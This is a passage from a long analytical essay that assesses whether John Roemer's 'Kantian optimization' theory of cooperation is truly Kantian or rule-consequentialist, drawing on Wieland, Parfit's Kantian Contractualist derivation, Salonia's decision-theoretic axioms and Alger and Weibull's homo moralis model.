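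Wieland's answer is less helpful to Roemer. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017) point out in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* that a Kantian optimizer doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs. This causes no problem in a symmetric game, where the others want what she wants. But in the game where player 1 wants both players to choose A and player 2 wants both to choose B, player 1 chooses A whatever player 2 prefers. Wieland objects to the same indifference in the fisher. He also doesn't present his account as an interpretation of Kant, so agreement with it would not show that Roemer has read Kant correctly.

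### A worse world can still be willed

The defence fails at its last step, because two different tests can both forbid free riding. In the ten-person game, Wieland's argument gives a reason against giving nothing while hoping to gain from the pot, but not against everyone giving five units, which leaves each person with 20. A Kantian optimizer also has to reject giving five, because everyone would have 30 if they all gave ten.

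A defender might argue that this shortfall is a contradiction because the player's purpose is to have as much as possible. But if that means the most she can get given what the others do, giving nothing passes and giving everything fails, which is the opposite of Roemer's result. When everyone gives ten, she has 30 and could have had 37 by keeping her units, so giving ten defeats her purpose. When everyone gives nothing, she has 10 and could not have had more by acting differently.

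To get Roemer's answer, the defender has to say that the agent's purpose is to have as much as she can when everyone acts as she does. Giving ten is then the only action that achieves this purpose. But a person with this purpose is already a Kantian optimizer, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove.

Appealing to a contradiction in the will seems a stronger defense, but it would rule out too much. On Korsgaard's reading, every agent must will the general effectiveness of her own will, and 30 units would let her do more than 20. But Kant's argument against refusing help concerned a world where people's plans would regularly fail because nobody helped, whereas people have twice what they started with when everyone gives five units. If willing a law were contradictory whenever some other law would leave people with more, nobody could take a day off as long as everyone working every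 day would make people richer. The wide duties, which let people choose when and how much to help, would disappear.

White (2009) relies partly on those wide duties in *Kantian Ethics and the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Some scholars had suggested that Kant's ethics could save people from the bad outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. White thinks this claims too much, because Kant's theory contains no specific duty to cooperate in such games. He argues from the categorical imperative and the distinction between strict, perfect duties and wide, imperfect ones.

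White's conclusion is compatible with Wieland's. A prisoner's dilemma specifies payoffs, but Kant's test applies to maxims, and players with the same payoffs can have different purposes. "Cooperation" may not even be good. In a prisoner's dilemma between two sellers who each gain by undercutting the other, cooperating can mean fixing prices, which a general duty to cooperate would require.

Roemer sometimes describes his idea in a way that comes closer to Kant. In the fishing example in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer 2017), the "implicit moral commandment" is to fish 5 per cent longer only if one would be happy for everyone to do the same. Like Kant's formula, this rules out some actions and permits the rest. Suppose that all players in the ten-person game now give five units. A player may not cut her gift to four, because if everyone did, each would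 end up with 18 instead of 20. She may raise it to six, because if everyone did, each would have 22, but she may also stay at five.

Roemer's definition of equilibrium is stricter. It excludes five because every player would prefer that everyone give more. If he kept only the commandment, his theory would look more like Kant's, but it would lose its main result, because players could stop at five, or stay at zero, and never reach an efficient outcome.

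### A theory that adds up nobody's welfare

Roemer's defenders can also argue that critics misclassify his theory. A rule consequentialist counts everyone's good, whereas a Kantian optimizer looks only at her own payoff. She differs from an ordinary selfish person because she limits herself to choices that everyone could make, as Kant also requires. On this argument, she is closer to Kant than to the rule consequentialists.

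The history of the idea gives the argument some support. Roemer says he owes the formulation of simple Kantian equilibrium to a 2003 paper by Brekke and colleagues. The person in their model asks which action would maximize social welfare if everyone acted as she does. Roemer replaced social welfare with her own payoff, and he thinks the difference becomes crucial when people are not alike.

Both premises are true of the theory as he defines it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre separate two features of Kantian optimization. The player considers only "isopraxes", their word for outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and she ranks these by her own material benefit. The features are independent, so if we keep the first but let her rank outcomes by total welfare, she becomes a rule utilitarian of Harsanyi's kind. Since the rival theories both consider what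 happens when everyone acts the same way, this feature can't show which of them she is closer to, and neither theory shares her selfish ranking.

#### Hypothetical imperatives

Kantians will object more strongly to that ranking. In the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do if she wants something, from the categorical imperative, which binds her whatever she wants. Roemer's explanation of cooperation sounds hypothetical. He writes in the 2015 paper that cooperating may be the only way for a person to satisfy her self-interested preferences. If she no longer wants what cooperation brings, she has no reason to cooperate. The charity donors in Maniquet's example each had to give 10 units when they cared enough about the needy and nothing when they cared less, although the needy were just as poor.

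Roemer could reply that preferences determine only what each person chooses, while the instruction to do what one would like everyone to do applies to all. He could add that Kant's lying promiser also has a purpose, and that without it his maxim would contain no practical contradiction. This is fair, and it affects Wieland's argument too, since the fisher escapes the contradiction if he doesn't care about the lake. But in Kant's test a purpose matters because the universal law would defeat it. The promiser gets the same verdict however much he wants the money, whereas in Roemer's theory how much a donor cares can determine whether she has to give at all.

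Roemer also does not apply the instruction to everyone. His conditional Kantians cooperate only if they expect enough others to do so. In *Tax policy colloquium, week 4*, a blog post about a talk by Roemer, Shaviro (2019) mentions philosophers who object that a conditional Kantian is not a Kantian. Shaviro accepts this as a matter of definition but finds the objection unhelpful. He does not want to be a "sucker" who cooperates among defectors or a "jerk" who defects among cooperators, and he thinks many people feel the same way.

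The philosophers' objection needs some refinement, because a Kantian maxim can contain a condition. For example, everyone could act on the maxim "I will recycle if at least half of my neighbours do, so that our effort is worthwhile." But Roemer's conditional Kantians use the condition to decide whether to universalize at all, and if too few others cooperate, they choose as Nash optimizers do. Kant's formula applies to a person's maxims whatever her neighbours do.

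### Why a cooperator cooperates

Kant also cared about motives. In another example from the *Groundwork*, a shopkeeper charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but Kant gives his action no moral worth because he does not do it from duty. A Kantian optimizer who cooperates for her own benefit seems to resemble him. If she does, she lacks the kind of motive Kant admired, but this would not make her action wrong, since the shopkeeper's prices are fair whatever his motive.

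Roemer describes the Kantian optimizer's motive in different ways. In 2015 he called it "entirely" self-interest. In 2017 he wrote that many people believe taking the action they would like everyone to take is "the right thing to do", and that morality moves them to do it.

Both descriptions can be true if self-interest and morality explain different parts of her choice. In the ten-person game, self-interest explains why she prefers that everyone give ten units rather than nine, but not why she gives her own ten when she could have 37 by keeping them. She needs another motive to keep her from making an exception of herself, and Roemer's later description supplies it. That motive is much closer to Kant's, even though she still uses her own payoff to decide what is right.

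Experiments on cooperation provide only limited evidence about motives. Roemer discusses a trust game in which two players start with equal amounts of money. The first may send some of hers to the second, and the experimenter multiplies whatever she sends. The second then decides how much to return. If neither knew who would go first, a risk-averse Kantian would want the first player to send everything and the second to return half of the combined total.

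In 34 games run by Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 11 first players sent everything, and three of their partners returned the Kantian amount. Roemer sees "no reason to suppose that group welfare motivated anyone". But partners received more than the first players sent, so a first player who wanted to make the group as rich as possible would also have sent everything, and her choice doesn't show which motive she had.

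Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre had people play a prisoner's dilemma and asked for their reasons. Each player earned €10 if both cooperated, €6 if both defected, €15 for defecting alone and €1 for cooperating alone. Thirteen of the 46 participants cooperated. When another 20 people faced the same payoffs, but the result depended on the temperature in Istanbul instead of on another person, none chose the action corresponding to cooperation. Many people therefore treat a choice differently when it involves somebody else.

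In several such experiments, cooperators most often said that their choice raised joint earnings. The next most common reason was that they had chosen what they would like everybody to choose. Only a few said that they liked helping others or thought it wrong to take advantage of them. This supports Roemer's view that cooperation differs from altruism, but it counts against his conjecture that cooperators don't aim at the highest total. The samples were small, and people may not know their own motives. Even the second reason could come from a rule consequentialist.

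### A patrol that suits every player

Kant's humanity formula, which forbids treating people merely as means, raises a problem about the people harmed by the cooperation, whereas the objection from motive concerns the person who cooperates.

Suppose ten landowners keep forced labourers, and each owner has 10 units to spend. They can fund a patrol to catch labourers who escape. Each unit given to the patrol is worth 0.3 units to every owner, because it prevents the loss of labour. These are the payoffs of the ten-person public-good game. Each owner would rather leave the expense to the others, but if all of them give everything, each ends up with 30 units instead of 10. A selfish Kantian optimizer among them therefore gives all 10 units. The labourers are not players, so their suffering doesn't affect the result.

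The humanity formula condemns the patrol directly, because the owners treat the labourers merely as means to their own wealth. It makes no difference that every owner would like all the others to contribute.

The formula of universal law can reach the same verdict if "everyone" includes more than the owners. Wieland applies the test to someone who takes a slave to avoid working. In a world where everyone takes slaves, other people would enslave him too, and he would have to work after all. The landowner in Roemer's model does not consider this possibility, because he imagines only other landowners acting as he does.

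If we consider only the patrol, the argument from free riding strangely condemns an owner who wants the patrol but pays nothing, because he makes an exception of himself among the owners, just as the fisher did. A Kantian can avoid condemning him for that alone by first testing his maxim of keeping forced labourers, which fails. Kantian optimization has no such earlier step, because it starts from a game whose players, actions and payoffs are already specified.

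A defender could add the labourers to the game. The labourers would want no patrol and the owners would want a well-funded one, so the two groups would not agree on what everyone should do. There would be no simple Kantian equilibrium, and the theory would no longer recommend the patrol, but it would not imply that the patrol was wrong either.

The defender could instead assume that the owners care somewhat about the labourers, as Roemer's theory allows. Owners who cared enough would prefer that nobody fund the patrol. But owners who felt nothing for the labourers would still have no reason to stop funding it, and Kant wanted a principle that binds such people too.

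### If "Kantian" is only an analogy

Roemer's defenders could give up the claim to interpret Kant. They might argue that borrowing one idea, the question "What if everyone did this?", is enough to justify the model's name, and that objections about maxims and contradictions are therefore irrelevant. Istrate's *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) reports that Roemer himself recognizes how loose the connection with Kant is.

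This works for the mathematics, because the proofs about efficiency hold whatever we call the equilibrium, but it doesn't work for Roemer's claim that his results support Kantian optimization as the right way to think about morality. The name makes Kant's moral theory seem to support that claim, which it does not, for the reasons already given. Roemer can defend the name as an analogy, but then he needs a separate argument that the theory is morally right.

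So how well the name fits depends on whether the theory is one of rationality or of morality, and Roemer admitted he had been ambiguous about this. Sloev and Lianos describe the wider debate similarly, as being about whether Kantian optimization can count as rational or has to rely on motives other than material gain.

Suppose Kantian optimization is a theory of rationality. Economists usually call a choice rational if it best serves a person's preferences, given what others do. By that standard, cooperating in the ten-person game is irrational even among people who trust each other. A player who trusts the others can be sure she won't end up with 3 units, but she also knows she could have 37 by keeping hers. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre use a broader standard, by which a person is rational if she has consistent aims and chooses what serves them. A Kantian optimizer meets it if one of her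 aims is to act as she would like everyone to act. But so would a person with many other aims, including some that Kant thought immoral. On this answer, "Kantian" describes only the form of her question, so a neutral name would do just as well.

If the theory is a moral one, its name is a claim about its content, and the objections apply in full. The theory would have to explain why giving five units is wrong when everyone could do it and benefit, and why the labourers' treatment matters if no landowner cares about it. Kant's formulas answer both questions differently from Roemer's definition.

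Kant would not have seen rationality and morality as alternatives, since he thought that reason requires people to obey the moral law. A Kantian could therefore answer "both" to Roemer's question. But Kant thought reason requires people to act on principles they can will for everyone, whereas Roemer's optimizer looks for the action she would most like everyone to take.

The Montreal Review's *Kantian ethics and economics* describes another way to bring Kant into an economic model, which is to treat perfect duties as constraints and imperfect duties as preferences. An agent respects the constraints no matter what she must give up, but she can weigh imperfect duties against other things she wants. In the ten-person game, a player who accepted a perfect duty not to free-ride would rule out giving nothing while relying on the others. She could then weigh the group's needs against her own plans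 to decide how much to give, and might settle on five units.

The essay calls this use of Kant very superficial, because his moral philosophy is much more than a list of duties. But it separates two questions that Roemer combines. The constraints determine which actions the player may take, and her preferences then determine which of those she chooses.

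## Does Kant's own test lead to rule consequentialism?

Several philosophers have argued that Kant's own principle leads to consequentialism once we work out what it requires. If they are right, a theory could be both Kantian and rule-consequentialist. Critics who call Kantian optimization rule-consequentialist usually mean that it is not Kantian, but they would then need a separate argument to show that.

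### Mill's charge

In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill accused Kant of failing "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in a world where everyone adopts outrageously immoral rules. In Mill's view, Kant shows only that the consequences of universal adoption would be "such as no one would choose to incur".

Mill claims that Kant's contradictions are not real and that his test relies on consequences instead. Kantians can answer the second claim by citing Kant's discussion of the lying promise. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) note in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that Kant argues that a general licence to make lying promises would make promising impossible, not that it would be disastrous.

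Mill's doubt about the contradictions has more support. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, accepts that promising might disappear if everyone thought lying promises permissible, but he finds no such contradiction in most other wrongs. Most liars act on the maxim "lie when it benefits me", not "always lie". Parfit argues that everyone could adopt this maxim and some lies would still work, because even selfish people usually gain more by telling the truth, so most statements would be true and listeners would go on believing them. Theft and murder for gain would sometimes succeed too.

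The contradiction test also condemns some acts that are right. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lies work because the police trust people to tell the truth. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would stop believing what people told them, so the civilian's maxim fails for the same reason as the lying promiser's.

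Even if Mill is right on both points, that does not make Kant a rule consequentialist. A rule consequentialist looks for the code with the best results, whereas Kant, as Mill reads him, only rejects rules whose results nobody would choose. Many rules, such as the rule that all ten players in the public-good game give half their units, have results that are acceptable but not the best.

### Could Kant have been a utilitarian?

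In *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, the essayist Brian Tomasik quotes the British philosopher R. M. Hare's argument that Kant reached his strict conclusions because he thought maxims had to be very simple. If we must choose between "always preserve human life" and "destroy human life whenever you please", we will probably choose the first. But a more complicated maxim, such as "preserve people's lives when that is in their interests", can also be universal. Tomasik adds that the maxim of choosing whatever action has the best expected consequences also seems to pass Kant's test, since consequentialists would be glad if everyone adopted it.

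In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) applies Korsgaard's practical reading to such a maxim. He thinks that if everyone tried to promote the good, more good would result, so the universal law would not defeat the agent's purpose. Korsgaard objects that maximizing any kind of good is a substantive aim, while moral principles must come from the form of practical reasoning alone. Cummiskey replies that Kant himself thought reason gives everyone certain ends, including the happiness of others. If reason requires us to have this end, it might also require us to promote it as effectively as we can. Kant held that strict duties limit how we may pursue it, but Cummiskey says Kantians have to show this rather than assume it.

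These arguments don't derive consequentialism from Kant's formula. A maxim that passes the test is permissible, and incompatible maxims can all pass. Cummiskey himself concludes only that the question remains open. His claim about the results is also doubtful. Parfit, following Sidgwick, thinks things would probably go worse if everyone believed they should always do whatever has the best results than if everyone held certain other moral beliefs.

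### Parfit's two revisions

Parfit revised Kant's formula of universal law in two ways, then tried to derive rule consequentialism from it. He gave the argument in lectures in 2002. People often describe those lectures as the core of the book he later published, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

Parfit began by removing maxims from Kant's formula. Suppose an egoist whose only maxim is "do whatever would be best for me" saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. He cannot rationally will that everyone adopt this maxim, since he would suffer from other people's egoism, so Kant's formula seems to imply that he acts wrongly in saving the child. Parfit thinks this is absurd and concludes that whether an act is wrong depends on what the person intentionally does, whatever policy they are acting on. A Kantian could reply that the egoist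 is acting on a narrower maxim about rescuing people for a reward, which might pass Kant's test.

Parfit's other revision changes whose will counts. In Kant's formula, each person considers what she herself could will. Parfit applies this to a white hotel owner who excludes Black guests during segregation. The owner can will that every hotel owner do the same, because they already do and no hotel will ever turn him away. The landowners who fund a patrol to catch escaped labourers could defend themselves in the same way.

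Some philosophers have tried to solve this problem by reinterpreting Kant. Thomas Nagel suggests that we imagine being in everyone's position, and Rawls suggests that we imagine not knowing which position is ours. Parfit finds neither idea in Kant's discussions of the formula. He adopts a proposal by T. M. Scanlon, which he also considers a revision of Kant, and calls the result the Kantian Contractualist Formula. On this formula, people should act on the principles that each person could rationally will everyone to accept.

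To apply it, each person separately imagines that she has the power to choose the principles everyone will accept. She knows who she is and how she would fare under each set of principles. A principle passes only if every person could rationally choose it. Nobody bargains, so the rich and powerful can't get better terms by threatening to walk away.

### From the revised formula to the best principles

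Parfit calls principles "optimific" if things would go best when everyone accepted them. His argument runs like this:

1. We ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles.
4. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
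5. So we ought to follow the optimific principles.

Parfit argues from the revised formula to rule consequentialism. He assumes that people know the relevant facts, including what reasons they have. By the "best" outcome he means the one that everyone has most reason to want from an impartial point of view. Which outcome is best can depend on how benefits are distributed as well as on their total, so his conclusion need not be utilitarian.

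Parfit argues that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles, even people who would do badly under them, because the choice affects so many people. Suppose a community of 100 million rich people votes on whether each should pay a $10,000 tax to help the world's poorest people. If one woman's vote decides the result, voting yes will cost her $10,000 and give the poor $1 trillion. Parfit says the benefit to them would be more than 100 million times her loss. Even if she gave a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own, their gain would count for more than 100 times as much as her loss.

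Choosing principles for everyone is like casting this vote, because billions of people, now and in the future, would accept them. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue who would die young under the optimific principles, as would the people she loves. Under the alternative, several million strangers would die young instead. Parfit claims only that it would be rational for Blue to choose the optimific principles, not that she has to.

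To show that no other principles pass, he considers people who would do much worse under a significantly worse set of principles. Unlike Blue, these people have no conflict between their reasons, because the worse principles are worse both for them and impartially. They therefore could not rationally choose those principles.

Parfit thinks this argument could also help rule consequentialists answer the charge that it is incoherent for them to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. They can say that breaking the rule is wrong because everyone could rationally will that everyone accept it.

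### When the numbers are small

The argument is less convincing when two codes have nearly the same results. Suppose they differ only in that Blue dies young under one and two strangers die young under the other. If Blue gives each stranger a millionth of the weight she gives herself, she doesn't have sufficient reason to choose the code under which she dies. The strangers can't rationally choose the code under which they die, because it is worse both for them and impartially. So there is no code that all three could rationally choose.

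Parfit admits that his claims may not apply to codes that are only slightly worse than the best. He suggests widening the conclusion to cover principles that are best or close to best. But both codes in this example are close to best, so the wider conclusion doesn't give Blue and the strangers a code they could all choose. To get one, he would have to rely on his more controversial view that a person always has sufficient reason to give up her life to save two strangers.

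The number of people saved also matters when people act on the principles. Blue may have sufficient reason to choose a principle that will save millions of people, but when she has to act on it, her sacrifice may save only a few. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* (2016) argues that Parfit's formula is inconsistent with his view of reasons, because people would often have sufficient reason to do what is best for themselves and those close to them, even when the formula makes doing so wrong.

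Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that people don't always have sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires, so either rule consequentialism is false or people sometimes lack sufficient reason to be moral. Parfit could keep his derivation by accepting the second option, but morality would then have less authority than he seems to think.

### Prohibitions on harming people

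Many people believe that it is wrong to kill one person even if this would save a few others. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) disputes Parfit's claim that people choosing principles would lack decisive reasons to choose ones that forbid such killing. If they had such reasons, they could not rationally choose optimific principles that allowed it, and Parfit's argument would fail.

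In *Responses*, Parfit answers a related objection from McNaughton and Rawling by saying that when we work out which principles everyone could rationally choose, we must set aside our beliefs about which acts are wrong. Otherwise we would reason in a circle, saying that killing is wrong because we could not rationally choose principles that permit it, and that we could not choose them because killing is wrong. Parfit points out that Kant also avoids this circle, since he never gives the wrongness of lying promises as the reason why the lying promiser can't will his maxim.

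This is a good reply to anyone who appeals directly to the wrongness of killing. But people may have other reasons to want a prohibition, and Parfit does not exclude these. He says, for example, that people can appeal to their need to rely on one another when they choose a principle about promises.

An objector might therefore say that, apart from morality, people have a strong reason not to want others to kill them as a means of saving someone else. If only the victim has this reason, Parfit can say that the number of lives saved outweighs it, as in Blue's case. If everyone has an impartial reason to care whether people are killed in this way, that reason affects which outcomes are best, and the optimific principles may prohibit the killing. The objector would need a reason that is decisive for the person choosing the principles but does not affect which outcome is impartially best.

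### Sacrifices that do no good

Other critics attack the rule consequentialism that Parfit derives. *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*, published in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, offers one counterexample, and Portmore offers another, about climate change. Portmore's is an instance of the ideal-world objection. In his example, people can prevent a disaster only if nearly all of them make large sacrifices, and nobody is going to. Portmore argues that rule consequentialism still requires each person to make the sacrifice.

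Parfit replies that the best code could include a conditional rule. This rule would tell people to follow the ideal rules unless some others have not, and in that case to do whatever would make things go best given what the others do. If nobody else makes the sacrifice, a person who keeps her money follows this rule. Parfit accepts that people would act rightly whether all or none of them made the sacrifice.

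This removes the requirement to make pointless sacrifices, but the disaster could still happen even if everyone followed the rule. Simple Kantian equilibrium rules out that outcome if everyone would prefer that all make the sacrifice, but multiplicative Kantian equilibrium does not.

Parfit also points out that a worse rule would have the same results if everyone followed it. Under this rule, people must follow the ideal rules unless some others have not, in which case they may do whatever they like. Since somebody has always broken the rules, this would permit almost anything. He therefore suggests, much as Ridge does, judging rules at different levels of compliance. He had raised the same problem for Kant's formula of universal law, so the Kantian side of his derivation may need a similar change.

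### Is the revised formula still Kant's?

Kantians can complain that Parfit reaches his conclusion by changing Kant's theory. The philosopher Simon Kirchin asked whether we should be content to "jettison" so much of the familiar moral theories. Parfit replied that sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew. Many Kantians had reluctantly concluded that the formula of universal law could not work, and Parfit thought his two revisions made it work.

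But Parfit also changed what makes a principle fail. In Kant's version, a maxim fails if willing it as a law involves a contradiction. In Parfit's version, a principle fails if somebody lacks sufficient reason to choose it, which depends largely on how much good or harm would result. Parfit therefore gives consequences the role that Mill accused Kant of giving them. He argues for abandoning the test of contradiction in conception, using cases such as the civilian who lies to the police. Still, someone who thinks that contradiction is essential to Kant's test has no reason to accept the first step of the derivation.

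McNaughton and Rawling also question what the agreement among Kant's formula, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's theory proves. Parfit was encouraged that all three support the same principles, but they answer that theories will of course agree if someone has modified them to do so. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, adds that philosophers who look for the best version of each theory choose the versions that fit their moral intuitions, so these versions unsurprisingly have similar implications. He thinks Parfit should have included common-sense morality in the agreement.

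These points make the agreement weaker evidence, but the derivation does not depend on the agreement. If its premises are true, the revised formula leads to rule consequentialism. Parfit says that Kant was not a consequentialist and that he himself is working out what Kant's principles imply.

### What Kantian optimization would need

Kantian optimization is closer to the formula Parfit started with than to the one he ended with. When he applies the unrevised formula, he assumes that people could not rationally will a world that would be worse for them. He finds that the formula works best when many people can act in the same way, each act has similar effects, and the harm falls roughly equally on everyone. His examples include overfishing and pollution, and he thinks the formula handles such cases better than act utilitarianism or the Golden Rule. Roemer's theory also works best in these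 cases. When the harm falls on a separate group, as with the forced labourers, neither test protects that group.

Parfit's conclusion would cover Kantian optimizers only if they had impartial reasons. He says that his formula could not succeed if all reasons came from self-interest or from people's own desires, because there would be no set of principles that everyone could rationally choose. In the ten-person game, a selfish player who could choose any principle for the group would have everyone except herself give, which would leave her with 37 units instead of 30. Each of the others would want to be the exception too. Roemer avoids this disagreement by comparing only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, while Parfit does so by claiming that everyone has some reason to care about other people, whatever they want.

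Kantian optimizers would also have to choose general principles instead of actions in a single game. In the game with actions A and B, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose A, and each gets 2 if both choose B. Suppose the outcome with the higher total is better. If both chose A instead of B, player 2 would lose 1 and player 1 would gain 3, so player 2 has sufficient reason to accept A only if she gives player 1's payoff at least a third of the weight she gives her own.

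Now suppose she chooses a principle for $N$ pairs of players, including her own, and gives every other person's payoff a weight of $w$. Her partner would still gain 3 from A, and each of the other pairs would gain 2 in total. She has sufficient reason to choose A if

$$w(2N + 1) \ge 1.$$

If $w$ is one millionth, this requires 500,000 pairs. If $w$ is zero, no number of pairs is enough.

We could instead suppose that benefits to the worse off count for so much more that B is the better outcome. Player 1 would then have to accept a loss, and with enough pairs Parfit's reasoning would lead to B. His argument therefore does not determine which outcome is better.

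The players would also need a different standard of choice. Roemer's optimizer looks for the action she would most like everyone to take, but Parfit requires only that each person have sufficient reason to accept a principle. Player 2 can accept A by Parfit's standard even if she would rather have B. Everyone, including outsiders like the labourers, must be able to accept the principle.

With these additions, a theory could reach rule consequentialism by Parfit's route and still arguably be Kantian in origin. But unlike in Roemer's definition, a player's own preferences would not decide what she should do.

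## In what sense is caring about universalized outcomes consequentialist?

Economists who model universalization often call it non-consequentialist, while Roemer's critics call it a form of rule consequentialism. The two groups use "consequentialist" in different senses, so their claims don't contradict each other.

In economics, a person is a consequentialist if her ranking of actions follows from a ranking of their actual results. If two actions would have the same results whatever other people did, she must be indifferent between them. Moral philosophers also use the word for theories, such as rule consequentialism, in which outcomes other than an act's own results determine what is right. Rule consequentialism is non-consequentialist in the economists' sense because it doesn't judge an act by that act's own results.

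### A choice that no ranking of results can explain

Salonia uses a small game to show why universalization doesn't fit the economists' definition. Two players each go left, middle or right, and receive these amounts of money:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes middle | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 goes middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
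| **Player 1 goes right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 first believes that player 2 will go left or middle, with equal probability. In a second scenario, he believes that player 2 will go middle or right, again with equal probability. This table gives player 1's chance of getting the money under each belief, and what he would get if both players took the same action:

| Player 1's action | Chance under the first belief | Chance under the second belief | Payoff if both take it |
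|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Right** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A player who cares only about universalized outcomes goes left under both beliefs, because left is the only action that pays if both players take it. Under the first belief, going left gives him an even chance of the money, while another action would certainly have given him nothing. Under the second, going left is certain to give him nothing, although another action would have given him an even chance.

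He faces the same prospects both times, yet his choices reveal opposite preferences between them. Salonia concludes that no complete and transitive ranking of material outcomes can produce this pattern. A player indifferent between the two prospects could make both choices, but his indifference would not explain why he always goes left.

Concern for the other player doesn't explain the pattern either. Both players always receive the same amount, so a selfish player, an altruist and someone who dislikes inequality all want the best chance of getting the money. Any of them could go right under both beliefs, and none would go left under the second belief.

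A rule utilitarian who considers only rules that give both players the same instruction would also go left both times. Economists can call her choice non-consequentialist because it doesn't follow from what she expects to happen, but philosophers can call it consequentialist because she goes left for the sake of the good that would result if both players did.

The example depends on how we name the actions. If we swapped the names "middle" and "right" for player 2 only, every action would yield a payoff when both players took it, and player 1 would no longer have a reason to insist on left.

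### Adding actual and imagined results

Most people who universalize probably also care about what will actually happen. Salonia represents such a person by a weighted sum. If she chooses a single action $a$ without randomizing, its value to her is

$$U(a) = (1-\kappa)\sum_b \mu(b)\,u(a,b) + \kappa\,u(a,T(a)).$$

Here $\mu(b)$ is the probability she assigns to the other player choosing $b$, and $u$ is the value she places on an outcome. $T(a)$ is the other player's action that she counts as equivalent to $a$, which could be the identical action, a change by the same proportion or an equal sacrifice. The first part of the formula is ordinary expected utility. The second is the utility of the universalized outcome, which she weights by $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1.

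Suppose the money is worth 1 to player 1 in the game with three actions. Under the second belief, going left is worth $\kappa$ to him. Tossing a coin between middle and right is worth 1/2 whatever his $\kappa$ is, because he would get the money half the time against the player he expects, and also half the time if both players tossed coins. So he goes left only if $\kappa$ is more than 1/2.

Salonia proves that a person's ranking of actions has this form exactly when it satisfies five conditions. The most distinctive condition weakens the independence axiom of ordinary decision theory. Under that axiom, a person who prefers one action to another must still prefer it after mixing each with the same third action in the same proportions. Salonia requires this only when the person universalizes all three actions in the same way.

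The Kantian optimizer who defects a quarter of the time shows why the full axiom fails. She values cooperating for certain at 2 and defecting for certain at 1. The usual axiom implies that no mixture of the two could be worth more than 2 to her, but she prefers a mixture worth 2.125. An experimenter could look for this kind of violation.

The theorem leaves $u$ open, so, as in Roemer's grid, a person who universalizes may or may not be selfish.

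#### What money can compensate

An ordinary consequentialist will give up any action if someone pays her enough. Salonia argues that this isn't always true of people who universalize, because they also care about what their action would lead to if others acted equivalently. If they cannot choose the action they prefer, they suffer a loss that money may not compensate for.

His formula supports this for a person with $\kappa = 1$, because a private payment changes only what actually happens, to which she gives no weight. But a person with a lower $\kappa$ may accept a private payment if it is large enough. Suppose player 1 has a $\kappa$ of 0.6 and values money in proportion to its amount. Under the second belief, going left is worth 0.6 to him and the coin toss is worth 0.5. A private payment of 0.25 makes up the difference, because he gives it a weight of 0.4, which makes it worth 0.1 to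 him. Even a person with $\kappa = 1$ could accept a payment that was open to everyone who gave up going left, since she would then imagine both players receiving it.

Roemer measures welfare by material payoffs when he proves that Kantian equilibria are efficient. Salonia objects that these payoffs don't show how well people who universalize have done by their own standards. If a player with $\kappa = 1$ were the only one to give in the ten-person game, she would end up with 3 units, but she would have made the best choice by her own ranking, which values it at 30. Salonia suggests that a measure of welfare for such people might include their freedom to choose the action they prefer.

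### Does universalization belong to preferences?

The universalizers whom Laslier compared with altruists come from *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), which also makes universalization part of a person's preferences. If she chooses $x$ and the other player chooses $y$, her utility is

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $\pi$ is the material payoff. This is Salonia's formula with "the same action" as the test of equivalence. Alger and Weibull call anyone with such preferences *homo moralis*. At one extreme is the selfish *homo oeconomicus*, with $\kappa = 0$, and at the other is *homo kantiensis*, with $\kappa = 1$. Like Roemer, they see an application of Kant's categorical imperative here, in the second term.

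Alger and Weibull arrived at these preferences by asking which would survive natural selection. In their model, people meet in pairs and don't know each other's preferences, but they may be more likely to meet their own type. For a rare new type, the "index of assortativity" is the chance of meeting another of its kind. It is 1/2 when siblings interact and 0 when people meet at random. They show that *homo moralis* is evolutionarily stable when $\kappa$ equals this index, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are unstable.

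In the first prisoner's dilemma in this report, *homo moralis* cooperates if $\kappa$ is more than 1/2, whatever she expects the other player to do. Suppose a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors, and each has a probability $\sigma$ of meeting another cooperator. They get 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, so their average payoff is $2\sigma$, while the defectors get about 1. The cooperators therefore spread if $\sigma$ is more than 1/2. They spread because of the payoffs they actually get when they meet each other, although they may cooperate because of what would happen if everyone did.

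Salonia thinks standard choice theory doesn't allow Roemer's distinction between people's preferences and how they optimize. Economists infer preferences from choices, so if two people choose differently in the same situation, they have different preferences by definition. Optimizing is only a way to find the highest-ranked option. He proves that every simple Kantian equilibrium in a two-player game is also a Nash equilibrium between two people with the preferences of *homo kantiensis*. Such a person isn't tempted to free-ride, because free riding ranks low in her own preferences.

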